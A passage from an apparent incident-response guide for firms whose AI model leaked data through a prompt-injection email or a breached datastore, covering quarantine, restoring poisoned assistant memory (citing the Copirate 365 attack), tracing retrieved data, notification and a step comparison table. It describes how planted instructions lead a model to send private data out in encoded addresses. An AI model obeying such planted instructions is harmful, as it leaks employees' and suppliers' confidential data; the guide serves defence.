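4. **Find and remove other copies.** They search every mailbox for the sender, the attacker's server address and similar wording, since each copy may differ slightly. Forwarded messages, quoted replies, attachments and calendar invitations can also contain the text. They move the copies to quarantine, then clear them from the search index and cached answers.
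5. **Clear the memory.** Intrinsec describes Copirate 365, an attack in which researchers planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory that affected later conversations. Staff save a copy of the memory of every employee whose assistant read the email, then restore the version from before it was read.
6. **List what the assistant retrieved.** For each affected question, they list the private items in the context and compare them with the outbound addresses. Data in an address may be encoded, so a simple search for a contract price isn't enough.
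7. **Notify.** The firm tells the affected employees, the suppliers whose prices leaked, the assistant's vendor and any regulator that the law requires. Legal staff should join at the start, because a deadline may already be running. EU data protection law generally allows 72 hours after a company becomes aware of a breach of personal data.

The quality of the logs determines how much the firm has to disclose. In the earlier example of an email to 2,000 employees, 400 employees asked a question that retrieved the email, and the model followed its instructions in 20 of those cases. If each context contained ten private items, good outbound records would let the firm review only 200 items. Without those records, it would have to treat all 4,000 as possibly stolen. Mandiant warns that companies with gaps in their logs may have to assume and disclose the worst case.

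Staff should reopen the channels one at a time, after each has passed its tests again. They should also practise shutting the channels off, so that they can find the switch quickly during an attack.

### Responding to a breached datastore

If an attacker has broken into the datastore, the firm has to close off their access to it first, because turning off images in the assistant won't stop them. The order of the remaining response steps changes too.

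| Step | Planted email | Breached datastore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut the outbound channels | Isolate the datastore and block the way in |
| 2 | Revoke the affected sessions' tokens | Revoke every credential in the store, and warn the owners of connected systems |
| 3 | Preserve the context and the email | Preserve a copy of the database, the server and their logs |
| 4 | Find and remove other copies | Look for other ways in, including new accounts |
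| 5 | Clear the memory | Compare prompts, memory, the search index and permissions with trusted copies, and restore them |
| 6 | List what the assistant retrieved | List what the attacker could read and what the logs show he read |
| 7 | Notify the people affected | Notify the people affected |

The firm should revoke stolen tokens at once, but it shouldn't store new ones until it has closed the flaw, because the attacker can steal those too. It has to warn the owners of connected systems early because the attacker may already be using the tokens there, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts.

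Blocking one way in may not be enough, because a second attacker may have another before staff have read the first alert. Mandiant reports that when one group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The comparison in step 5 matters because an attacker who could write to the store may have left instructions in a system prompt or a retrieved passage. If the firm fixes only the database flaw, the assistant could keep leaking data through an indirect attack.

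Sometimes the firm won't know which kind of attack it faces, for instance when a customer finds one of its contracts on a criminal website. The firm should then cut the outbound channels and restrict access to the datastore at the same time. It may be able to identify the kind of attack from the logs. If the assistant retrieved the contract in the same context as an outsider's email, and its answer contained an unknown address, the attack was probably indirect. If the logs show thousands of contract reads with no request number, it was probably direct.
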